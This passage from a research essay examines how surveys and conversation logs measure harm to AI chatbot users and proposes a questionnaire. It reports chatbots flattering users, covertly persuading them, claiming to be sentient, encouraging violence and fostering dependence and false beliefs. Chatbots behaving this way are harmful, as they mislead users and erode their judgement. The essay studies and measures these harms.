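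Trial staff also ask about short, recent periods, whereas Varadarajan and colleagues asked AI users about the past 12 months. People forget minor problems that have cleared up, so a checklist should find more problems that an open question misses when it covers a year than when it covers a week. De Vries and colleagues' small diary study of people with diabetes fits this.

### Harms that people don't notice

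A checklist helps people report problems they forgot or thought not worth mentioning, but not problems they're unaware of. Users may still believe something false that a chatbot encouraged, or may never have checked a wrong answer. Their writing may have got worse without their noticing, because they haven't tried to write without AI for a year.

Suppose a chatbot has harmed 100 people and all of them know it. Perhaps 25 would report the harm in answer to an open question and 90 on a checklist. If only 40 of them know it, and they report it at the same rates, the figures fall to 10 and 36. The checklist still produces 3.6 times as many reports, but the gap shrinks from 65 people to 26. The other 60 people won't report the harm, however long the checklist is. The number of false reports from unharmed people doesn't fall in this way, so they make up a larger share of the total.

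Recent experiments suggest that people often don't notice when a chatbot agrees with them too readily, which is one possible source of harm. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students fix faulty machine-learning models with two chatbots, one that went along with their mistaken ideas and one that corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable one. When interviewers asked what differences they had noticed, only seven described anything like agreeableness. Five mentioned other things, such as tone or formatting, and 12 had noticed no difference. Many blamed their own prompts for the chatbot's poor answers.

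The students' ratings show why the choice of question matters. They rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, but said the one that corrected them offered more alternative ideas and that their work had improved more with it. They could report what had happened without realising that the other chatbot had misled them.

The interviewers then raised the subject of overly agreeable chatbots in everyday life, and 12 students described real cases. Eight of these 12 had not noticed the agreeableness in the experiment. Naming a problem can evidently remind people of cases they recognised at the time, even if they have just missed another. With only 24 students, these results are suggestive at best.

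*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a similar result from written answers. Of people who had used a flattering AI, 7% described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had used a non-flattering one. If people had recognized the flattery, fewer of them should have described the flattering AI this way. But more than 90% of each group didn't mention objectivity, and some of them may have noticed the flattery without writing about it.

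People can also misjudge whether AI has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries often swayed participants who had marked them as unhelpful. A participant in *Reactive Writers* (2026) denied being influenced by an AI writing assistant, and two others said they had begun accepting its suggestions without reading them to the end.

Other studies are more encouraging. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who caught the chatbot flattering them. Some noticed the extravagant praise, and others tested it on subjects they knew or compared its answers with other sources. These methods work best for people who already know the subject or take the time to check. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), users whose chatbot was covertly trying to persuade them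 sensed it only slightly more than other users did, by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale.

Unnoticed flattery isn't always harmful, either. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a range of decisions to make, some with a chatbot's advice and some without. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument favoured what the person was already inclined to do, but its advice still brought people with opposite inclinations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann think users allow for the amount of flattery they are used to. The advice moderated the choices of weekly AI users more than it did those of occasional users. In Bo and colleagues' study, too, the agreeable chatbot did less damage to the beliefs of heavier chatbot users, although they were no better at noticing that it was agreeable. Experience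 with chatbots may therefore protect people from the effects of flattery without making them better at reporting it.

Slow harms are harder to notice because no single day stands out. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an effect that builds over time. Someone who starts to find friends more tiring could easily blame the friends. Cheng and colleagues' participants were often surprised and unhappy when they saw an analysis of their own prompts.

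Many chatbot users do report growing dependence when asked about it directly. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University poll in which 39% of American adults who use AI chatbots said they were becoming overly dependent on them for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. Far fewer people raised dependence or loss of skill in Anthropic's interviews, which named no harm, but the topics and samples differ too much for this comparison to measure the effect of question format. The 39% also leaves out anyone who has become dependent without noticing.

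Questions about concrete events avoid part of this problem. Most people can say roughly how many others they talked to yesterday, or whether they acted on a chatbot's medical advice without checking it, even if they see no harm in either. Zhao and colleagues asked questions like these daily and found that people who gave up AI for two weeks saw more of other people, and that the difference grew over that time. When the same group was asked an open question about how their social interactions had changed, 42.3% of the answers described little or no change and 41.5% described an improvement.

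The drawback of asking about events is that an event isn't necessarily harmful, because most unchecked advice may be good. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* mentions a person who followed ChatGPT's advice on eating less salt and was hospitalized with bromism, a form of poisoning. Before the diagnosis, this person could have reported changing their diet on a chatbot's advice, but not that the advice was poisoning them. Researchers who ask about events need a comparison group or some other check to find out which ones caused harm.

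### Attachment and embarrassment

People don't necessarily prefer the chatbot that serves them best. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people each discussed political topics with one of four versions of a chatbot. In a separate test, in which a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the most agreeable version. Yet people found the accurate version less satisfying than the others and rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, while the most agreeable version got 4.47. The instructions also affected the chatbot's tone, so people may have disliked its manner rather than its disagreement. In either case, a general rating question could make the more reliable product look worse.

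A user who is fond of a chatbot will probably answer an open question with what they like about it. A checklist makes them consider each problem in turn, so attachment should widen the gap between the rates the two methods produce. But if the items blame the chatbot, a loyal user can reject them all. This is guesswork, because none of these studies relates attachment to the number of harms people report. Attachment may be strongest among people with few alternatives. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people do or don't confide in chatbots, takes its title from the words of one such participant.

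People may also notice harm to others more easily than harm to themselves. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) found that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. Drawing on the same Pew survey, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support. Health information and emotional support are different uses, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

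Some users know that AI may distort their meaning and accept it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 669 people could edit an AI's version of a paragraph they had written. Warnings about this distortion had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's version or preferred it to their own. Someone who accepts the distortion may not think of it as a harm when answering an open question, but could still tick "changed my meaning" on a list.

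Embarrassment probably matters less in online surveys than in trials, where people often answer a doctor in person. Clinicians in the antimalarial trials suggested that nurses or social scientists should ask the questions, because patients might find doctors intimidating. If people write more freely when nobody is watching, a checklist adds less to their open answers, so the two methods give closer rates. But Hobbs and colleagues found that privacy drew some people to chatbots, while worries about it kept others away.

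Sehgal and colleagues tested whether anonymity leads more people to admit using AI, though they did not study harm. They asked some workers on the research website Prolific directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. Other workers reported only how many statements on a list were true of them, not which ones. Some lists included the statement about AI and others did not, so the difference in average counts gives an estimate of the share of workers it applied to. That estimate was 14.2%, and the difference from 11.3% could easily be due to chance.

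Both figures are probably far too low. Among 408 weekly ChatGPT users whose histories the researchers could examine, 68.4% had used it on a study. About 63% of the workers in the survey used ChatGPT weekly, so if those workers behaved like the 408, at least 43% of the whole sample had used it on a study. The 408 may not be typical, and they had many chances to use it, having completed an average of more than 1,700 studies each. Since anonymity made little difference, forgetting seems to explain the underreporting better than shame does. AI help appeared in only 1% of the 408 users' submissions, so it would have been easy to forget.

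### What the news teaches people to report

Trial participants normally hear about known side effects before they take the drug, so they all start with much the same list. Chatbot users learn about possible harms from the news, which covers delusions and suicides far more than missed refund deadlines. People who have read about a harm can name it when asked an open question, so publicity should narrow the gap between open-question and checklist rates only for well-known harms.

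Publicity might also change what people report without changing what happens to them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), detailed warnings changed how people saw a flattering AI but did not make them less susceptible to its advice. This evidence is indirect because the experiment tested labels instead of news stories and measured opinions of the AI instead of reports of harm.

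### Who answers

Researchers running a drug trial have a list of everyone who started, so they at least know how many people dropped out. Most surveys of chatbot users have no such list. Any survey of current users, including Anthropic's interviews, misses people who quit after a bad experience and people who stayed away because they expected harm. In Hobbs and colleagues' study, LGBTQ+ participants used chatbots for personal advice less often than other participants, and gave worries about flattery as one reason. Missing both groups probably lowers the measured harm rate, but it isn't clear whether this affects open questions or checklists more.

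Paid panels also leave people out. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to find 625 participants, who had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The most dependent users may well have refused. Money can also affect who stays. In the two-week group, whose members could earn an $80 bonus, 85.9% completed the experiment's final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group, whose members could earn less than $6.

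Careless respondents are another problem. Hobbs and colleagues discarded 21 of 100 completed questionnaires because they showed signs of bots or poor quality. Someone who ticks boxes at random but leaves the text box blank raises only the checklist's rate, which widens the gap between it and the open question's rate.

Studies that ask people to share their conversations also include only those who agree to do so. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 companion chatbot users who donated their chat histories were more likely to be single than those who did not. They had also used chatbots for longer and told the chatbots more about themselves.

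People who seek out a form to report harm already have one in mind, so an open question would probably draw out most of what they came to say. Relatives can also report harm the user doesn't recognise. The second-hand form in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* includes a question about whether the person ever said that the AI was conscious, alive or a real person, which a parent or partner could well have heard. They are much less likely to know about a bad night or a private conversation. The wording can also confuse them. "What is your gender?" appears among the form's questions about the affected person, so some relatives may have given their own.

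None of these studies measured how a difference between the two populations changes the gap between open questions and checklists, so every direction in the table is an inference. The last column rates the evidence behind each one.

| How chatbot users differ | Likely effect on the gap (inferred) | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline | Wider, if events from any cause count | Moderate: background symptoms are common in surveys |
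| No comparison group | None, but both formats may miss small effects | Moderate: one randomised trial of giving up AI |
| Unknown dose, several products | Unclear | Good that the dose is uncertain, none on the gap |
| No staff who expect reports | Wider | Weak: interviews at two trial sites |
| Longer periods to remember | Wider | Weak: one small diary study |
| Harms that users don't recognise | Narrower in percentage points, with a similar ratio | Moderate that people miss flattery and influence, weak for other harms |
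| Attachment to the product | Wider, unless the items blame the chatbot | Weak: studies of approval, not of harm reports |
| No person to be embarrassed in front of | Narrower | Weak: an experiment on admitting AI use found no clear effect of anonymity |
| News coverage of AI harm | Narrower for well-known harms | Weak: one experiment with warning labels |
| People who quit or stayed away are missing | Unclear, though both rates are probably too low | Moderate that they are missing, none on the gap |
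| Careless respondents on paid panels | Wider | Weak: one small survey |
| People who come forward to report harm | Narrower | None: reasoning only |

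## Can conversation logs show which answers are right?

Researchers can use conversation logs to check some answers about what a chatbot wrote, but logs are much weaker evidence about what happened to the person afterwards. If Marta says that the chatbot gave her the wrong refund deadline, a researcher with her log can look up the exchange. Drug trials have no such record of what a tablet did to someone, which is partly why they have no gold standard for headaches or nausea.

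### How a log becomes a rate

Researchers choose conversations, such as a random sample from one week, and define a category, such as signs of suicidal thinking. People or a language model then label each conversation. If a model does the labeling, the researchers check its labels against human readers' labels on a smaller sample. They then count the labels and divide by the number of messages, conversations or users.

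*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the labelling rule can change a measured rate. The researchers studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the six work. A language model read each of 10,000 conversations from September 2025 four times, looking for signs of suicide or self-harm risk. It flagged 576 conversations (5.8%) at least once, but only 258 (2.6%) at least three times. For another 10,000 conversations from December, the researchers counted only those flagged at least three times, and found 224. The rate therefore fell by 13% under the three-flag rule, though comparing 224 with the 576 flagged at least once in September would suggest a fall of 61%.

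Clinicians also read 600 random conversations without seeing the model's labels and found suicidal or self-harm content in six (1.0%). With the three-flag rule, the model flagged all six and five others, so its flags alone would have given a rate of 1.8%. Its specificity was 99.2%, but nearly half of its flags were wrong because the content was rare. Six cases are too few to estimate its sensitivity precisely (the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%).

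Researchers can correct for such errors because they can reread the text. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) corrected for a model's errors in labelling 2,977 UK police incident logs, and the share of logs with "uncertain" signs of vulnerability fell from 17.3% to 5.7%. Such a correction can make the labels fit the text better, but it can't show whether anyone came to harm.

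### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gives the same estimate for users who show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% for those who show signs of possible psychosis or mania. The three percentages can't be added together, because one person can show more than one kind of sign. For every 100 million weekly users, 0.15% is 150,000 people.

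Like the alerts in chatbot trials, these figures are not harm rates, and some of the conversations may have helped. One Ash user in Stamatis and colleagues' study wrote that their urge to self-harm had gone away after they talked to the chatbot. Emotional attachment is closer to a harm, because OpenAI's definition of concerning use includes attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

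OpenAI also gives rates per message of 0.05% for suicide and 0.03% for attachment. The suicide rate per message includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, while the rate per user covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on such low rates, and that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases. It doesn't publish the specificity behind these estimates, and wrongly flagging 0.15% of unaffected users would be enough to produce the whole suicide figure. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, so their agreement is little evidence that the prevalence figures are accurate.

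### From a week to a year

Surveys often ask about the past year, and a weekly share can't be converted into a yearly one without knowing how often the same people reappear. Suppose that 100,000 people all use a chatbot every week, and that its developer flags 150 of them (0.15%) each week. Over a year that makes 7,800 flags, with at most one per person per week. The yearly share is then:

yearly share = 52 × weekly share ÷ average number of flagged weeks per flagged person

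| Who the developer flags each week | People flagged at least once in the year | Yearly share |
|---|---|---|
| The same 150 people every week | 150 | 0.15% |
| People who each appear in 12 weeks | 650 | 0.65% |
| People who each appear in 4 weeks | 1,950 | 1.95% |
| 75 people who appear every week, and 75 new ones | 3,975 | 4.0% |
| 150 people at random | about 7,500 | 7.5% |
| 150 new people every week | 7,800 | 7.8% |

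The same weekly figure fits yearly figures that differ by a factor of 52. The figures in the lower rows are probably too high for distress, because distress tends to last or come back. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) found in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* that people with more symptoms of depression had more months in which over 5% of their conversations were about mental health.

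Real users also come and go. If each person used the chatbot in only half the weeks of the year, 100,000 weekly users would come from a pool of 200,000 people. Even with 150 new people every week, the yearly share of that pool would be 3.9%.

Varadarajan and colleagues' yearly figure of 3.0% for frequent harm falls within the range in the table, but this is no evidence that the figure is right. They asked a selected group how their conversations had affected them, while OpenAI looked at what all kinds of users had written. Even if weekly rates could be converted perfectly to yearly ones, the two would still measure different things.

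### Logs from people who report harm

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained and read usable logs from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some had answered a survey advertised online and by word of mouth, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, the support group with the web form for reporting harm. The logs of all 19 show delusions because the researchers left out any that didn't.

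After reading samples of the logs, the researchers drew up 28 codes, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. A language model then went through all 391,562 messages and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. The researchers counted most codes as present if they scored at least seven, but required at least nine for codes about suicide, self-harm and violence.

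By this count, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. These are shares of messages from 19 extreme cases, so they don't show what proportion of chatbot users are affected.

The labels were only moderately reliable. On a test set of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human readers 77.9% of the time. Two researchers checked every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of 133 for violent ones. Checking flagged messages removes false positives, but it can't find messages the model missed.

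The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence after a user expressed violent thoughts. The figure is a third in the introduction and a chart, but 17% in the main text. The 17% is probably a mistake, because the chart gives 16.7% as the share of cases in which the chatbot *discouraged* violence.

Journalists had independently confirmed the events described in some participants' logs, which is good evidence that those participants' reports of harm were broadly true. But Moore and colleagues had no logs from people who said they were unharmed. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained flattery or similar behaviour, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether that share is unusual. The study therefore can't show whether logs could be used to distinguish people who were harmed from people who weren't.

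### Conversations that users liked

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, started instead with conversations from users who had not reported any harm to them. They used versions of Claude to label 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". A conversation had this potential if it could give the user false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions. The most common severe form, potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

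The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written for them. They found these signs for false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. They regard these rates as likely lower bounds, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

These rates depend on which conversations are included, just as survey results depend on who responds. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the total. If many more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if its relationship advice stayed the same.

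The share of users affected also differs from the share of conversations. If severe potential for false beliefs occurred in conversations at random, someone who had 200 conversations in a year would have a 14% chance of at least one such conversation. The true share of users who have one is probably much lower, because people who bring a conspiracy theory to a chatbot are likely to do so repeatedly.

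Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's labels were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate, severe). This test is lenient because a conversation that a human labeled moderate and the model labeled severe would pass, even though that error would raise the measured rate of severe cases.

The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values or taken on moral judgements that weren't theirs, partly because the researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret.

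A thumbs up is a general rating, and here it would have been a poor guide to which conversations were risky. This fits the experiments in which people failed to notice a chatbot's flattery. But the label may not have been right every time it conflicted with the user's rating. Some flagged conversations may have been harmless, and some users may have sensibly wanted a direct answer. The ratings also come only from people who chose to give one, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply.

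### What a log leaves out

Suppose Marta's log shows her talking to the chatbot at 2 a.m. on three nights of her bad week. It confirms that she was awake, but not whether the conversations kept her up or she started them because she couldn't sleep. The depression study had the same problem. People with at least moderate symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for everyone else, but the researchers couldn't tell whether insomnia, worry, shift work or something else explained the difference.

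That study also tested how well language in the logs could predict answers to a standard checklist of depression symptoms. Given one person above the threshold for moderate symptoms and one below it, the best model would tell which was which about 59% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so researchers who want to know how people feel still have to ask them.

Log analysis can also miss things that people did type. One Ash user had worked out a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and how imminent it was. When the user later wrote only in the code, the chatbot's safety software didn't react. A model may make the opposite error and label a violent role-play as a real threat.

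A log also usually covers a single product. In their study of AI help with online surveys, Sehgal and colleagues asked ChatGPT users which other chatbots they used but did not collect their logs from those chatbots. If a woman ticks "gave me dangerous advice" because of another chatbot's reply, a researcher with only her ChatGPT log would wrongly count her answer as false.

### Testing both question formats against logs

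No published study appears to have checked answers to both an open question and a checklist about harm against the respondents' own conversation logs. Such a study could recruit a thousand people who agree to share their past month of conversations, then randomly give half of them an open question and the other half a checklist. Asking for the logs first would prevent the question from influencing who shares them. Readers who haven't seen the answers would label the logs.

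Suppose the logs show that in each half the chatbot discouraged 100 of the 500 people from talking to friends or family. The answers might look like this:

| | 100 people whose log shows it | 400 people whose log does not | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 15 report it | 2 report it | 3.4% |
| Checklist | 60 report it | 40 report it | 20% |

The checklist's rate equals the rate in the logs only because its 40 unsupported reports happen to offset the 40 cases it missed. Even the logs couldn't show how many of the 100 people had actually lost touch with a friend.

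The nearest study is about companionship. *The Rise of AI Companions* asked 1,131 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, to choose their main reason for using chatbots from four options. Companionship was the choice of 11.8%, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "partner" when they described their relationship with a chatbot in their own words. This reverses the pattern in drug trials, probably because the closed question allowed only one answer, whereas a checklist would have let people tick both entertainment and companionship.

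Of the 237 people who shared logs, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. This figure doesn't show which of the two questions was more accurate, because people chose which conversations to share, and someone can have one such conversation without companionship being their main purpose. The paper also reports that only 47.8% of those who hadn't chosen companionship had such a conversation. Both figures could be true only if about 86% of the people who shared logs had chosen companionship, compared with 11.8% of the whole sample.

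Cheng and colleagues compared how 52 people ranked their own uses of AI for personal questions with the labels software gave 140,834 of their messages. Only 12 people correctly named their most frequent use. Some of the others may have understood the categories differently from the software, although 92% agreed afterwards that its report on them was accurate. The questionnaire covered the benefits of AI but listed no harms, to avoid pushing people towards a particular answer, so it can't show whether people remember harmful conversations any better than ordinary ones.

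## How should a study of AI users ask about harm?

Medical researchers haven't agreed on one way to ask about harm, but many use an open question and a checklist together. *Evaluating harm associated with anti-malarial drugs* covers 39 studies in which researchers gave people a treatment and followed what happened. Twelve of these studies combined general questions with structured ones, which name particular symptoms or parts of the body. Ten used only structured questions, and seven used only general ones. Some researchers asked general questions to avoid suggesting answers, some used lists to catch what people had left out, and one gave habit as the reason.

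Mandimika, Barnes and colleagues (2017) then tried to get malaria researchers to agree on how to ask, in *Working towards consensus on methods used to elicit participant-reported safety data*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate proposals anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's earlier ratings. The panel favoured asking about a change in health, for example "Have you observed any change or new complaint" since the last visit. It rejected wording that implies the drug caused a problem, such as asking whether a child had a side effect from the drug. It couldn't agree on "How have you been feeling?", although that was the most common kind of general question in the earlier survey.

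The panel also approved 39 of 44 questions about specific symptoms, so its members evidently wanted a list as well. The panel gave expert opinions and did not test which wording gets more truthful answers. Only 25 of the 72 invited researchers took part, and ten remained by the last round. Still, the case against causal wording is strong, since some patients in the antimalarial trials left out symptoms they blamed on their work.

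Readers can judge a harm rate only if they can see the question behind it. In CONSORT Harms 2022, Junqueira and colleagues ask trial researchers to quote general questions word for word or publish the blank form, and to say when they asked. Researchers should also separate harms they looked for systematically from harms that came up in other ways, and state whether they are counting people or events. If they sorted harms by cause, they should say who decided and how. They should report zero for any harm they looked for but did not find. A survey of AI users could follow all of these rules.

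Reports of clinical trials often don't explain adequately how the researchers collected data on harm. *Adverse Event Reporting Quality in Cancer Clinical Trials* examined 123 publications on immune checkpoint inhibitors, a class of cancer drug. Of these, 99% gave the number of adverse events, but only 3% adequately described the collection method.

The best model for wording individual items is probably the National Cancer Institute's *PRO-CTCAE® ITEMS-ENGLISH (UNIVERSAL)* (2023), a library of questions about 80 symptoms for patients in cancer trials. Each question covers the last seven days. Depending on the symptom, patients report how often they had it, how bad it was at its worst, how much it interfered with daily activities, or whether they had it at all. They rate insomnia, for example, by severity and interference. Patients never have to say what caused a symptom, although the introduction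 mentions "side effects". They can choose "prefer not to answer" for sexual problems, and can add up to five symptoms of their own at the end.

Nobody answers all 80 items. The National Cancer Institute advises trial teams to choose items based on the harms they expect. This keeps the form short, but participants can report unexpected harms only on the blank lines at the end.

Because researchers choose their own items, two checklists can have little in common. Logan, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for identifying adverse drug reactions in primary care*, compared five lists of 12 to 25 items. Together the lists covered more than 40 symptoms, but according to the review's table, only constipation, dizziness, rash and diarrhoea were on all five. The shortest list comes from a trial by Weingart and colleagues, who sent it to patients in an electronic message. The rate of adverse drug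 events was 26.1% in that group and 25.6% among patients who were telephoned and asked without a list. Logan and colleagues suspect that 12 items were too few. But only about half of the patients replied to the message, so using a message instead of a call could also have hidden an effect of the list.

### A questionnaire for AI users

The model below adapts these methods to people who use AI. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested it.

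| Step | Wording | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "In the past 14 days, has anything in your life changed for the worse, or has any new problem come up, however small? It could be to do with your health, mood, work, money or relationships." | Yes (describe up to five, one per line); no; prefer not to say |
| List | "In the past 14 days, did any of these happen to you?" | For each event: yes; no; not sure; prefer not to say |
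| Anything else | "Did anything else bad happen that was not on the list?" | Yes (describe it); no |
| Severity | "How bad was it at its worst?" | Mild; moderate; severe; very severe |
| Attribution | "What do you think contributed to it? Choose all that apply." | Illness; work or study; money; another person; social media; an AI chatbot; something else; don't know |
| Start | "When did it start?" | In the past 14 days; earlier, but it got worse in the past 14 days; earlier, with no recent change |
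| Duration | "How long did it last?" | Less than a day; 1–3 days; 4–7 days; longer; still going on |
| Interference | "How much did it interfere with your usual activities?" | Not at all; a little; quite a bit; very much |
| Action | "What did you do about it? Choose all that apply." | Nothing; talked to someone I know; got professional help; changed how I use a product; stopped using a product; complained to a company; something else |

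The list has 14 events, in random order except that the question about self-harm comes last:

- slept badly on three or more nights
- felt low or anxious for most of a day
- saw or spoke to friends or family less than usual
- had an argument with someone close to you
- missed a deadline or an appointment
- lost money, or paid for something you did not want
- made a mistake at work or in your studies that took over an hour to fix
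- stopped, changed or put off a medical treatment without asking a professional
- struggled with a task that you used to manage without help
- acted on something that turned out to be untrue
- learned how to do something new
- finished something you had been putting off
- felt closer to someone
- had thoughts of hurting yourself

The descriptions of these events don't mention AI. By contrast, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) includes the item "I have lost interest in previously enjoyable activities due to using AI conversational agents". Users can agree with that only if they already blame the chatbot, and people who never use AI can't sensibly answer it. In the model, AI first appears after people have reported what happened, as one possible cause among several. The invitation should therefore describe a survey about daily life and technology, which is true and doesn't reveal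 that the subject is harm from chatbots.

Researchers would ask AI users what a chatbot did only after all these steps. They might ask, for example, whether it gave them wrong information. They would report the answers as rates of AI behaviour. If the events of Marta's month fell within the 14 days, she could report her bad nights and her argument without blaming the chatbot for either, and report the wrong refund date separately.

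The 14-day period is a compromise. *Reliability and validity of PRO-CTCAE® daily reporting with a 24-hour recall period* cites work by Mendoza and colleagues, who found that seven days was preferable to longer periods but that two and three weeks also worked well. They studied symptoms of cancer treatment, and people may remember a lost refund much longer than a spell of nausea. A longer period might suit rare and memorable events, but researchers should then ask about those events separately rather than extend the period for the whole list to a year.

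Asking about change can also miss long-standing problems. Someone who has slept badly for two years because of late-night conversations has no recent change to report. The list would still record the bad nights, and asking when they started would distinguish them from new problems.

Before using the questionnaire, researchers should watch a few people fill it in. *Development and feasibility testing of the taVNS adverse events questionnaire* reports that 12 volunteers thought aloud as they answered a questionnaire designed for people receiving electrical stimulation through the ear. Some found "malaise" unclear and "tinnitus" slow to understand, so the researchers explained both terms. With AI users, it would be worth checking whether "AI chatbot" makes people think of the AI summaries in a search engine.

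### Why the open question comes first

The open question has to come before the checklist, because seeing the checklist would influence people's answers to it. For the same reason, the software shouldn't let anyone return to the open question after seeing the checklist. Answering the open question first may still affect what people tick, and the experiment below would measure that effect.

Keeping both answers lets researchers see where they differ, as in the ear-stimulation study. In a pilot, 29 people completed 111 questionnaires, one after each period of real or sham stimulation. Staff first asked whether they had noticed any "stimulation symptoms", and the answer was yes on 73 questionnaires (66%). All 73 also had at least one tick on the symptom list, but so did 19 of the 38 questionnaires where the answer was no, bringing the total to 92 (83%). The first question may have contributed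 to the gap because it asked about symptoms of the stimulation, and a volunteer who felt tired could easily have blamed a long session instead.

Researchers should publish the open-question and checklist counts separately, because each is comparable only with rates from similar questions. A combined count of everyone who reported a harm in either format is useful too, but it can't replace the separate counts.

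### Objections

The most practical objection to asking follow-ups is length. The ear-stimulation questionnaire took five to ten minutes with about two dozen symptoms, and a questionnaire with six follow-ups for every event could take much longer. Researchers could ask about severity and attribution for every unwanted event, since the harm rate depends on both, and ask the other follow-ups only about the three worst events. People should answer the whole list before they see any follow-ups. Otherwise they will learn that each "yes" brings more questions, and some will start answering "no".

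A list may also suggest harms to people. The ear-stimulation researchers acknowledge that a detailed questionnaire may lead people to over-report minor symptoms, but they consider under-reporting the greater danger, a judgement their pilot didn't test. To limit suggestion, the model list leaves the cause out of each event and includes three good events so that it doesn't seem to be only about harm. Varadarajan and colleagues also mixed good outcomes with bad ones, and let people answer "not sure" or "not applicable". Good events can also help identify people who say yes to everything, although someone who had a busy fortnight might honestly do the same.

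A comparison group is a better safeguard than careful wording. In the ear-stimulation pilot, volunteers reported 123 symptoms over 55 periods of real stimulation and 112 over 56 periods of sham stimulation, or 2.2 and 2.0 per period. Without the sham periods, the 123 symptoms would have looked like the effect of the treatment. (The sham was a current applied to the earlobe, which can itself make the skin tingle, so the 112 were not all background.)

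Questions about self-harm may distress people, and someone in danger may say so in a text box that nobody reads for weeks. Researchers should let people skip the question, show everyone where to get help, and say at the start whether anyone will read the answers in time to respond. A team that can't ask about self-harm safely should leave the question out and state that its harm rate doesn't cover self-harm, rather than count the missing answers as zero.

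Coding written answers costs money, and coders disagree. If 450 people describe a problem and two coders each spend two minutes on every answer, the work takes 30 hours. The model questionnaire reduces this cost because people say yes or no before they write anything, and they rate severity and cause themselves. Researchers can therefore calculate the harm rate without coding the text, and need coders only to classify the harms people described.

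Coders also agree more often about concrete events than about interpretations. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, they agreed on 99.5% of accounts when coding for self-harm, but on only 73.5% when coding whether the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The gap remains after correcting for chance agreement, with kappas of 0.92 and 0.52. A team with little money could code a random sample of the answers and publish the rest, with identifying details removed, for others to code.

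### An experiment to measure the format effect

Researchers could also use the model to run a split-ballot experiment. They would randomly give half of the participants the open question followed by the list, and the other half the list alone. Everyone would then answer the same follow-ups.

Comparing the first half's open answers with the second half's list answers measures the format effect without priming, because neither half had answered anything else by that point. Comparing the two halves' list answers shows whether the open question changes what people tick. If it doesn't, later surveys can safely give everyone both formats.

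The main outcome should be the share of people who report at least one unwanted event of at least moderate severity that they think a chatbot contributed to. Applying the same period, severity and attribution rule to open questions and checklists avoids the weakness in Bent and colleagues' trial, where the open questions also had a higher threshold for what to report. Researchers should register this outcome before collecting any answers, because harm can be defined in so many ways that they could otherwise change it later. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a comparison of 102 medical trials with their protocols, which found that 62% of the trials had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome.

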